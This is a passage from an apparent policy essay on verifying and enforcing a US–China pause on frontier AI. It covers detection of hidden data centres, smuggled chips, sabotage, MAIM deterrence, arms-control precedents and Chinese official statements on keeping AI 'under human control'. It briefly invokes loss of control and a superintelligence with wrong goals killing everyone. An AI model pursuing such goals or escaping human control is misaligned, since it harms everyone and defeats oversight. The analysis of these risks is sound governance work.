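Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, inspectors could live on site, install cameras and, if they were still unsure, insist that the operator switch chips off. Confirming that a data centre has no power is much easier than working out what it is calculating, but switching off the chips would also stop any useful work they were doing.

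### Finding undeclared data centres

Satellites can often see the equipment that cools a secret data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but buildings that small rarely have cooling towers or large water chillers. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing unusual on the outside.

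Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be reliably detected down to a size of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that this number rests on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest site it missed used 3.2 megawatts, so the study didn't test sites of between roughly 3,000 and 10,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies may well do better than one researcher with public images.

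The limit also applies only to undisguised sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents in a disguised site, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The size of a hidden site matters because it affects what the site could do. The table uses the same realistic chip speed as the earlier calculations for MIRI's thresholds.

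| H100s at the site | Undisguised | Disguised by a government | Time to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | Time to match a large run of late 2026 (3 × 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very hard to find | Very hard to find | 10 months | 240 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to find | Very hard to find | 29 days | 24 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | Could escape detection | 3 days | 2.4 years |
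| 100,000 | Detectable | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 months |

A site just small enough to escape detection could exceed MIRI's ceiling in three days, but would need more than two years to match the results of one of today's largest training runs. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient every year, then a year from now a site of the same size would need only about ten months to match those results.

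As chips become more efficient, a building's power capacity also becomes a worse guide to how much computing power it holds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, partly because the computing power a chip delivers per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building could hold about ten times as much computing power in five years, but only if its owner could still get new chips.

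Electricity records might expose a site that looks ordinary from above. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. Many factories and cryptocurrency mines use that much too, so the records could direct investigators to a suspicious building but would not prove what was inside. They are least useful against a government, because it can control the electricity company.

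No government could secretly train a frontier model by linking ordinary devices to avoid using large buildings. Plan A estimates that training one would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the size of a frontier run. Several hidden groups of AI chips would be more practical, and each could be too small to detect by satellite.

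People may be a better source of information than buildings. A large secret project needs engineers, builders, guards and accountants, any of whom might reveal it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests similar rewards for revealing secret AI projects, with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Intelligence agencies could also look for unexplained hiring and chip purchases and intercept communications. But nobody knows how to reliably estimate the chance that these methods would expose a project, because it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. A small site employs fewer people who could reveal it.

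### Whether banned research has stopped

Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on AI research. Such a ban would be hard to check because experiments can be so small. About half of the new techniques behind two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft would let someone own twice that many chips without monitoring, and no known method could find every cluster of eight in the world.

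Anyone trying to improve frontier models eventually needs a bigger cluster, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a larger one. The most useful check might therefore be to examine every training run in declared data centres for unfamiliar methods. This would reveal a group's secret discovery when it tried to use it there, but it wouldn't help against a group with its own large secret data centre.

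Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. The companies that employ them could have resident auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978, and AI programs could check the companies' code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also interview researchers. Polygraph tests are a weaker option because their reliability for screening is unproven, although a doubtful result might prompt a closer look.

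A ban would also discourage research that inspectors could never find, because investors would leave and the risk of prison would deter most scientists. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. But this informal estimate is about people who fear the law, so it is weak evidence about a project that a government itself orders.

AI is also making cheating harder to detect. The leading companies already use it for a growing share of their research, and models lack the friends, debts and conscience that can lead people to reveal a secret. Once models can do all of the research, a secret project will need hardly any human experts who might confess. Inspectors could search the questions and answers of every declared model for signs of banned research, but they would miss a copy running on hidden chips. Power measurements wouldn't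 help much either, because a model designing a better training method uses electricity in much the same way as one answering customers.

For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying a research ban. Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion about limits on compute.

### Plan A's estimate for a secret project

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how a secret Chinese project would fare under Plan A. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States enforces its own policies competently. According to a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, there is an 80 per cent chance that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents,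 which does not account for later detection.

That many chips could repeat one of today's largest training runs in about six days. But by the start of 2029, the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, half of them used for AI research. In the branch with a secret project, China has about 500,000, or one for every 200 used for research elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan calculates an AI built with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage.

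A secret project would have to stay hidden and advance fast enough to win. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 per cent and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

This judgement is based on a model, and members of the team disagreed about it while writing. They still describe "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects. The scenario's agreement begins about a year before AI can fully automate programming, and one team member thinks secret projects would be much more worrying if it began later. Given how much programming AI already does, full automation may be close.

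A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might have another reason to cheat. If China sees slowing America as a goal in itself, signing Plan A while running a secret project is "a win for China no matter the outcome".

Signing would get China a slower America whether or not it cheated, so this doesn't show that cheating is better than compliance. But the objection does point to a weakness in using the estimate to argue that China would be deterred. A secret project can fail because someone discovers it or because it is too slow. Discovery could end the agreement, while a slow project that nobody finds only uses up some chips and electricity, and it leaves China better prepared if the agreement collapses for other reasons. A 90 per cent chance of failure would therefore discourage cheating only if much of it came from the chance of getting caught.

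### Smuggled and rented chips

American export controls make any later agreement harder to verify because they encourage smuggling, the kind of trade that inspectors would find hardest to reconstruct. When Nvidia sells a chip openly to a Chinese company, the sales record shows who bought it, but the record of a smuggled chip ends with a middleman, perhaps in another country.

Chip smuggling is a large trade. The technology analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that in 2024 eight smuggling networks each showed journalists that they had completed deals worth more than $100 million in H100s. At about $31,000 a chip, roughly the price in MIRI's estimate, the eight networks together would have sold at least 25,000 chips. Smugglers probably charge more, so the true number may be lower, but the chips could still fill a data centre close to the smallest size satellites can detect. Allen also reports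 that smugglers have deceived inspectors who announced their visits in advance.

US rules require exporters to trace who ultimately receives their chips, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds gaps in enforcement. After an agreement, Beijing would have to trace the chips that had been smuggled into China. Their owners would be unlikely to come forward without an amnesty, so Beijing might not know where all of them are. If American inspectors found an undeclared cluster, they would have to decide whether the Chinese government had hidden it from them or a company had hidden it from the government.

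Rented chips should be easier to monitor. When a Chinese company uses a data centre in Malaysia, the chips stay outside Beijing's control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network capacity. These records have not been enough so far, since the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China uses foreign cloud services to get round export controls. A customer can rent through another company, for example. But inspectors would need permission only from the host country and the operator, and the United States has influence over both because it can cut off their supply of chips.

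### Chips made in China

American influence over TSMC and Nvidia does not help inspectors count chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures. For that, they would need access to Chinese factories. This part of the problem is growing. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that Chinese policy has apparently been to favour domestic suppliers even if that means shortages. At that point, China had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy.

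Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because the process is too large and complicated. But China is working on the hardest step in that process. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* reproduces a Reuters report that former ASML engineers have built a prototype of an advanced chipmaking machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. They finished it in early 2025, and it fills almost an entire factory floor.

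In this case, China kept an important project out of public view long enough to complete a working prototype, although Reuters eventually learned about it. But the machine is enormous, and producing chips in quantity would take many of them, along with supplies and thousands of workers. A secret factory would therefore probably be easier to find than a secret data centre. The greater risk is that a known factory makes more chips than it reports. Inspectors could guard against this by living on site and counting the silicon wafers that enter and leave, if Beijing let them in.

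### Access for inspectors in China

Despite its reputation for secrecy, China publishes documents that could help reveal cheating. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese military released over three years, some of which show the military acquiring American chips. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified 856 organisations involved in building AI data centres and found that planned computing power exceeded official targets. At least 88 of the organisations had links to the military, the defence industry or entities under US sanctions. But Beijing could stop publishing such documents once they were used as evidence against it.

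Military use of data centres makes inspections harder. Chinese generals will not want Americans inside a building used for weapons research, and American commanders would have similar objections to Chinese inspectors. But an agreement that exempted military sites would give a country that wanted to cheat an obvious place to put its chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, with no right of refusal, but no country has ever used this power.

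Whistleblowers and interviews would also work less well in China than in the United States. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could supervise interviews to prevent abuse. In China, researchers would then have to speak in front of an official from the government their families live under. The party's control over the press and the internet would also make it harder for a worried engineer to contact anyone abroad. Foreign intelligence services would have to supply much of the missing information, and their successes and failures are mostly secret.

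China could learn about American projects from newspapers, lawsuits and former employees more easily than the United States could learn about Chinese ones. But China would have many more chips to account for, and some of the most capable American models are in private use. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how either country would check that the other was honestly enforcing the rules on its own companies, though an agreement between the two would require such checks.

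### Which cheats would probably be caught

A company that trained a banned model in a declared data centre would probably get caught, especially if inspectors lived on site. A government that tried to build a secret data centre with hundreds of thousands of new chips would probably get caught too, because it would have to divert the chips from a few closely watched factories and then hide the building, its cooling and its staff. Renting that much computing power abroad would also be risky, because a foreign operator would have to keep the secret.

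A government's best opportunity to cheat is to hide existing chips before anyone counts them. Tens of thousands of smuggled or unrecorded chips, divided among several ordinary-looking sites, might stay hidden for years. Long negotiations would give both governments more time to hide chips, which is a good reason to start counting well before an agreement is ready to sign. The hidden chips would become less of a threat as they wore out, provided the controls on new chips held.

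Small research projects would be the hardest to catch, which would matter most if one of them found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both had such a method. Each could then run it secretly, and the agreement would survive only if both were too frightened to try. According to the AI Futures Project page, a critic who wanted much tighter limits on research accepted that this would be very bad news, and argued that those limits would help mainly by delaying the discovery.

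## Whether a breach could be answered in time

In Gan's model, a country has at most 12 months to detect a breakout and act, and less as the pause goes on. After discovering a secret AI project, its leaders must use the remaining time to decide whether they trust the evidence, choose a response and wait for it to take effect.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, an accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then called for an inspection, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. That is fast enough to catch a project that needs months to reach the frontier. But the Council acts by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft addresses this by letting any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions"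 by itself, which the Council would review afterwards. The response to a Chinese breach would therefore depend on what the United States was willing to do alone, and the response to an American breach would likewise depend on China.

### Resuming development

The easiest response to a breach is to leave the agreement and start training again. This needs nobody's permission, and it is unlikely to start a war because it involves no attack. A government that caught its rival cheating would probably do it, unless it was so afraid of AI that it preferred to fall behind.

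Resuming AGI development in response to a breach punishes the cheat effectively, because the cheat loses the benefit of its rival's restraint, but it is a poor remedy. The secret project continues and the rival starts a hurried project of its own, which is the situation the treaty was supposed to prevent.

Resuming AI development after a breach would also be slower than it sounds. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. A country that had kept using its chips to serve customers could switch them back to training much sooner. But if the agreement had also banned research, many of the country's best researchers would have found other work.

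A government could also match the breach and go no further. In 1986 the United States, which had accused the Soviet Union of violating the unratified SALT II treaty, fitted cruise missiles to one more bomber than the treaty allowed. The two countries signed a new missile treaty the following year. The equivalent for AI would be to raise the ceiling by one step for both countries and keep the inspectors in place.

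### Sanctions and chip cut-offs

Economic sanctions usually take years to change a government's mind, and China can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. Within weeks Washington agreed to suspend a new export rule that mainly affected subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and Beijing suspended most of its new controls. The threat of similar retaliation would make it very hard for an American president to impose harsher measures over a data centre whose existence Beijing denied.

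A more basic problem with cutting off chips is that a secret project would already have the chips it needs to start. A large hidden site could match one of today's biggest training runs within months, long before a shortage of new chips would slow it. Even halting chip production altogether, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible, would only stop the project from growing in its second or third year, and would do so less reliably once China makes more of its own chips.

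A faster method would be to build chips that run for a limited period and then need a new digital licence signed by both governments. Finke describes this as each side holding the keys to the other's AI infrastructure. He thinks that without such an arrangement, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

The switch could take effect in days without killing anyone, but a government planning to cheat would hide chips that didn't have it. Withholding the licences would then shut down the declared data centres, including those that serve banks and hospitals, while the secret one kept running. Fear of such a severe penalty might prevent cheating, but the penalty would not end a breakout that had already begun. Both governments would also have to accept that a hostile power could switch off a large part of their economy.

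### Sabotage

Sabotage targets the project directly. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

An AI project would probably recover from a simple attack even faster. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a crash may set them back only a few hours. Quietly corrupting the training data or code could waste months of work if nobody noticed. Destroying a site's large electrical transformers could also delay training by months, because replacements are hard to get. Sabotage is probably too late once training is finished, because someone can store copies of the model elsewhere.

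Governments would be more willing to respond by hacking than by bombing, because they already hack nuclear powers routinely. In 2024 American officials said that Chinese hackers had positioned themselves inside US power and water systems, ready to disrupt them in a crisis, but the discovery did not lead to war.

Sabotage is also easy to hide among ordinary faults. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. Such frequent faults would help a saboteur who only wants to delay a project, but a nervous government might also blame its rival for a real accident and retaliate.

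### Military force

A large data centre is an easy target for a missile because it cannot move and depends on exposed cooling and power equipment. But a hidden project may be spread over several buildings, and an attacker that found one couldn't be sure it had found the rest.

MIRI's draft includes terms meant to keep an attack limited. The attacking country would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. That promise might hold if everyone accepted that a breach had occurred, but a government that denied the breach would see an attack on its soil as unprovoked.

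Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first atomic test in 1964, and sounded out Moscow about joint action, but decided against it. Since the United States would not bomb China to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to do so now that China has them.

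Nuclear weapons do not make a country immune from attack. In 2025 Ukraine used drones to destroy Russian strategic bombers at their bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival. An American or Chinese leader would have to start a war to stop a breach by force, perhaps based on satellite pictures and one defector's account.

Ferguson recalls a similar problem from the 1950s. Henry Kissinger argued that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because carrying it out risked Armageddon. The United States moved to "flexible response", which gave it options short of all-out nuclear war. An AI agreement would need similar options, because air strikes are a believable threat against a small country that ignores the treaty but much less so against one of the two powers that lead it.

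### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One proposal makes sabotage the main safeguard. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It starts from the premise, restated in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), that a superpower would threaten to disable a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn its lead into a permanent advantage. If both countries knew this, neither would try to build superintelligence, because the attempt would only bring on an attack.

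The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. A nuclear power can therefore wait for an attack and then retaliate, without needing to know what its enemy is planning. But under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must judge how close the rival is. If it misjudges, it may act too late and lose, or attack a project that was no threat.

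AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this difficulty is bigger than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. The most visible signs of progress are chips and data centres, but a breakthrough in algorithms would not change either. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that the strategy assumes outsiders can recognise a dangerous level of progress in time, and that an attack at that point would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

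The attack would also have to remain possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI may make projects much harder to hack or infiltrate, and concludes that deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. The forecaster Peter Wildeford is also doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Even successful sabotage usually only delays the work, and a country that has suffered it will hide its next project more carefully.

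Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that the threat is stable by itself. The proposal also calls for both countries to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let each other see some of what goes on inside them. Either country could take some of these steps alone, but others would need negotiation. So MAIM would probably work better alongside a treaty than as an alternative to one. With a written limit such as 10^24 FLOP, both governments would know what might provoke an attack, while the threat of sabotage would give the treaty a penalty that doesn't require the Council's consent.

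The arrangement would have to be mutual, so China could disable American projects on the same grounds. Few American officials would want to give Beijing that kind of veto. Letting the other side see into one's data centres would also help it plan sabotage.

### When openness makes a country vulnerable

Agreements to build fewer weapons are rare, even though they could save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries could prove they are complying by letting inspectors look wherever they want, but refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that would help in a war. They therefore find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete.

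In their model, one country may arm in secret and the other tries to find out. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that the other country detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded, and *k* the programme's cost. Let *S* be the total benefit of keeping the deal and *G* what the cheat would gain from success, compared with being caught. If both countries care about the future almost as much as the present, a deal can prevent cheating only when

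[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Suppose the programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, costs nothing and would bring the cheat five times the benefit of the deal. The chance of detection then has to be at least 44 per cent. If success is worth ten times the benefit, detection has to be certain. (These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a prize like superintelligence calls for such intrusive inspections.)

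The second condition is that the inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, so no deal is possible, even if both countries would prefer one.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no banned weapons left, because Saddam Hussein thought the United States would use them to help overthrow him. This left the suspicion that he was still hiding such weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted broad inspections for fear of revealing how weak its forces were. Limits on battleships succeeded because spies could count the ships without inspections.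 During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and they accepted inspectors only when they thought the inspections would reveal little else.

Large AI data centres should be among the easier cases. They are already visible in satellite images, so confirming their location to inspectors reveals little. Their contents are more sensitive, because they include the models, the methods used to build them and perhaps military work. Sealed computing facilities are meant to let inspectors check companies' declarations without revealing anything else. If they work, they would remove much of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. They can't help with searches for undeclared sites, because inspectors would have to enter buildings that may turn out to hold something unrelated to AI.

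A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would therefore be weak evidence of cheating. Iraq refused, and it had no banned weapons.

### What happened to earlier limits

The table compares three sets of international limits with China's own nuclear commitments.

| | What it limits | How others check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet missile treaties, from 1972 | Missiles, missile defences and later warheads | Satellites, with inspections from 1988 | Large cuts and some breaches, but the main treaties have ended |
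| Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975 | All biological weapons | No routine inspections | The Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme |
| Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and air samples | Nearly complete success, with one large illegal revival in China |
| China's nuclear commitments, from 1992 | Spread of nuclear weapons, and its own test explosions | Inspections at some civilian sites, and seismic stations | No proven nuclear test since 1996, but disputed allegations |

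The missile treaties show that bitter rivals can verify limits on their most important weapons, but also that governments respond slowly to a breach. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but Moscow did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty on missile defence. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty five years later. NIPP (2026), a paper from a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

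A five-year delay was tolerable because one radar or one type of missile could not have determined the outcome of the Cold War. With AI, governments may have less than a year in total to respond to a breach. They would have to decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of breach, since they have never managed to work it out that quickly afterwards.

The treaties did not last, either. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that the parties abandoned several of them and that Russia suspended the inspections and data exchanges under the New START treaty in 2023. New START expired in February 2026.

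The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging case. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and at about the same time set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and the United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992.

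Inspections might have exposed this much earlier. Inspections in the United States might have helped too, because some of the scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were also cheating. But Coe and Vaynman's problem arose here as well. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and biological defence programme.

The Montreal Protocol gives the most hopeful example, and part of it took place in China. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical once common in insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. The next year another team traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government had initially questioned whether illegal production could explain so much, but it raided factories and tightened monitoring,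 and emissions from the region soon fell to their earlier level.

Beijing enforced the rules after outsiders produced evidence it could not easily dismiss. But they needed about six years to do so, and the violators were small factories that the government had no interest in protecting.

### China's own record

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. A few years later the United States learned that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for uranium centrifuges. The United States decided not to impose sanctions, saying it had no proof that China's leaders had approved the sale, and China promised in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. An AI agreement would probably produce similar cases, in which a company breaks the rules and outsiders can't tell whether the government knew.

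In the same year, China stopped testing nuclear weapons. *Holding the line* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, presents the 30-year moratorium as proof of "restraint, reliability, and responsibility". American officials allege that China has carried out small tests in secret. One way to hide such tests is decoupling, or setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States has blown up a tunnel with ordinary explosives to learn how to recognise decoupled tests. The fact that it still needs such experiments suggests that very small explosions are hard to identify with confidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

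The United States and China also quarrelled over a missile that China launched from a submarine on 6 July 2026. ChinaTechNews's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reports that an American official complained at a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had warned only some of the countries concerned, and had given them at most two hours' notice. The Chinese ambassador, Li Chijiang, called the warning a goodwill gesture and the complaint "typical political manipulation and blatant double standards". China Military's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026) adds his objection that Washington was relying on a voluntary code. China has never joined that code, so his objection has some merit, and the episode is better evidence of poor relations than of bad faith.

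China's response to a 2016 international ruling is more worrying for a treaty with formal judgements. A tribunal found that China's claims to most of the South China Sea had no basis under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China has ratified. Beijing declared the ruling "null and void" and continued as before. The United States responded in much the same way in 1986, when the International Court of Justice ruled against it for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. Great powers tend to ignore rulings on matters they consider vital, and China and the United States would probably both consider AGI vital.

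On the whole, China has kept specific promises better than its critics suggest, but it has promised relatively little. It has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, and Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) (roughly, "Media: China and US hold preliminary talks on visits to nuclear facilities") reports that it still refuses any talks that might lead to one. But according to the same report, China was the first to propose that it and the United States visit each other's nuclear facilities. These laboratory visits would be far less intrusive than the inspections an AI treaty would need, but they would give both governments some practice.

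### Whether Beijing could bind its own laboratories

Some proposals for an AI treaty rely on national regulators that are independent of politicians. China has none, because every regulator answers to the Communist Party. The party's control can make enforcement very fast. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before what would have been the largest stock market launch in history. In 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which wiped out most of a large industry. If the party's leaders ordered Chinese companies to stop training frontier models, no company could successfully challenge the order in court.

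China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest parallel, since mines, like AI data centres, are buildings full of power-hungry chips. Before the crackdown of May 2021, China had more Bitcoin-mining computing power than any other country. Within two months its recorded share fell to almost zero. By early 2022, though, researchers at Cambridge University estimated that about a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining was in China, much of it secret. The ban had closed the big, obvious sites at once, but smaller operators hid or came back.

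Local officials often obstruct enforcement because they gain from growth and prestige, and an AI company or a data centre brings both. When Beijing began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment to protect their factories. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspectors, who did not depend on local officials. An AI treaty could provide for similar teams in the provinces where the data centres are.

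China's central inspectors would be no use if the central government were cheating, because party leaders who can close a company overnight can also exempt one from inspection. One-party rule therefore makes it less likely that a Chinese company could defy a treaty for long, but it removes most of the domestic obstacles to a secret state project. An American president would find such a project harder to hide, though the US government hid the Manhattan Project during the Second World War.

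Foreign inspectors can work in China alongside regulators who answer to the party. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese civilian nuclear sites, and international inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants many times. These inspections depend on the government's cooperation, but they don't require the regulators to be independent.

### Where the analogy with weapons fails

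Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) lists this among several differences that make AI harder to limit. It also compares the CFC market at the time of the Montreal Protocol, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The comparison is loose, since it sets an industry's sales against a company's value, but the AI industry is clearly much larger and would fight limits harder. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, while AI companies have no substitute for a better model.

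Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to restrain military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. The dilemma is unusually sharp for AI because the same improvement can make a model better at both programming and hacking. Unlike a country that gives up missiles, one that gives up AGI may lose medicines and economic growth, and that loss grows the longer the treaty lasts.

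This makes it more important to say when the limits will end. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. He recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. He would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice instead of the year in MIRI's draft. The shorter notice would help members respond to an outsider that was catching up, but would also give them less time to react when another member left.

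AI also changes faster than treaties do. The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing within the rules. A limit on training compute could fail in the same way, because better algorithms would allow more capable models to be trained within it. The limit might need an amendment every year, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty has not been amended since 1968.

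Nuclear weapons give their owners an advantage, but Scher argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including its makers. This difference could make AI easier to limit, because leaders who believed the argument would have little reason to cheat or to answer a rival's breach by joining the race. They might, however, think that sabotage or even an air strike was worth the risk of war.

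## What Chinese leaders and regulators say about losing control of AI

If two governments both feared AI, they could keep a pause with very little monitoring, though China would need to fear it more because it is behind. Chinese leaders and officials have written a good deal about losing control of AI. But a sentence from Xi Jinping counts for much more than one from a professor, and "control" does not always mean control of machines.

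### Whose words count

Xi's words matter most because the officials below him copy them. In July 2026 he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. A government standards committee put that sentence into its safety framework in September, and the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* reprinted it in November, both word for word, so the three texts count as one warning.

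The state can punish companies for breaking binding laws, whereas leaders use speeches to tell officials what to prioritize. Much of what China has published on loss of control is guidance, which ranks below law.

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the theory journal of the party's Central Committee. Officials read it to learn how the leadership wants them to understand a subject, so an idea printed there is at least acceptable to top leaders. Ministers speak with authority about their own work and tend to focus on the dangers their ministries are responsible for fighting. Scientists at state universities and institutes are the freest to speculate but have the least say over policy. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes an intense academic debate in China that seems to have had little influence on policy.

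### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi spoke on 17 July at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The first of his four points was about growth. According to the official bilingual text, he said countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and spread AI through every industry.

Xi's second point was about risk. He said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that governments should prevent its misuse and keep it "always under human control". In the next sentence he objected to "overstretching" national security and to countries that put their own security above that of others, a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls. His last two points were about cultural diversity and global governance, including help for poorer countries.

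He returned to the danger near the end and said that because AI is advancing so fast, governments must keep improving their measures to "forestall loss of control". He didn't explain what loss of control would involve or mention superintelligence or human extinction. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with speed and stability.

Journalists emphasized different parts of the speech. Fortune (2026) opened its report with Xi's call for a global effort and his complaint about national security. ChinaTalk picked out the passage on human control and judged that Xi had raised technical AI safety to the highest policy agenda, although one of its writers suspected he was performing for foreigners. The text supports either emphasis, but it doesn't support the idea that Xi wants AI to advance more slowly.

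### Three versions of a safety framework

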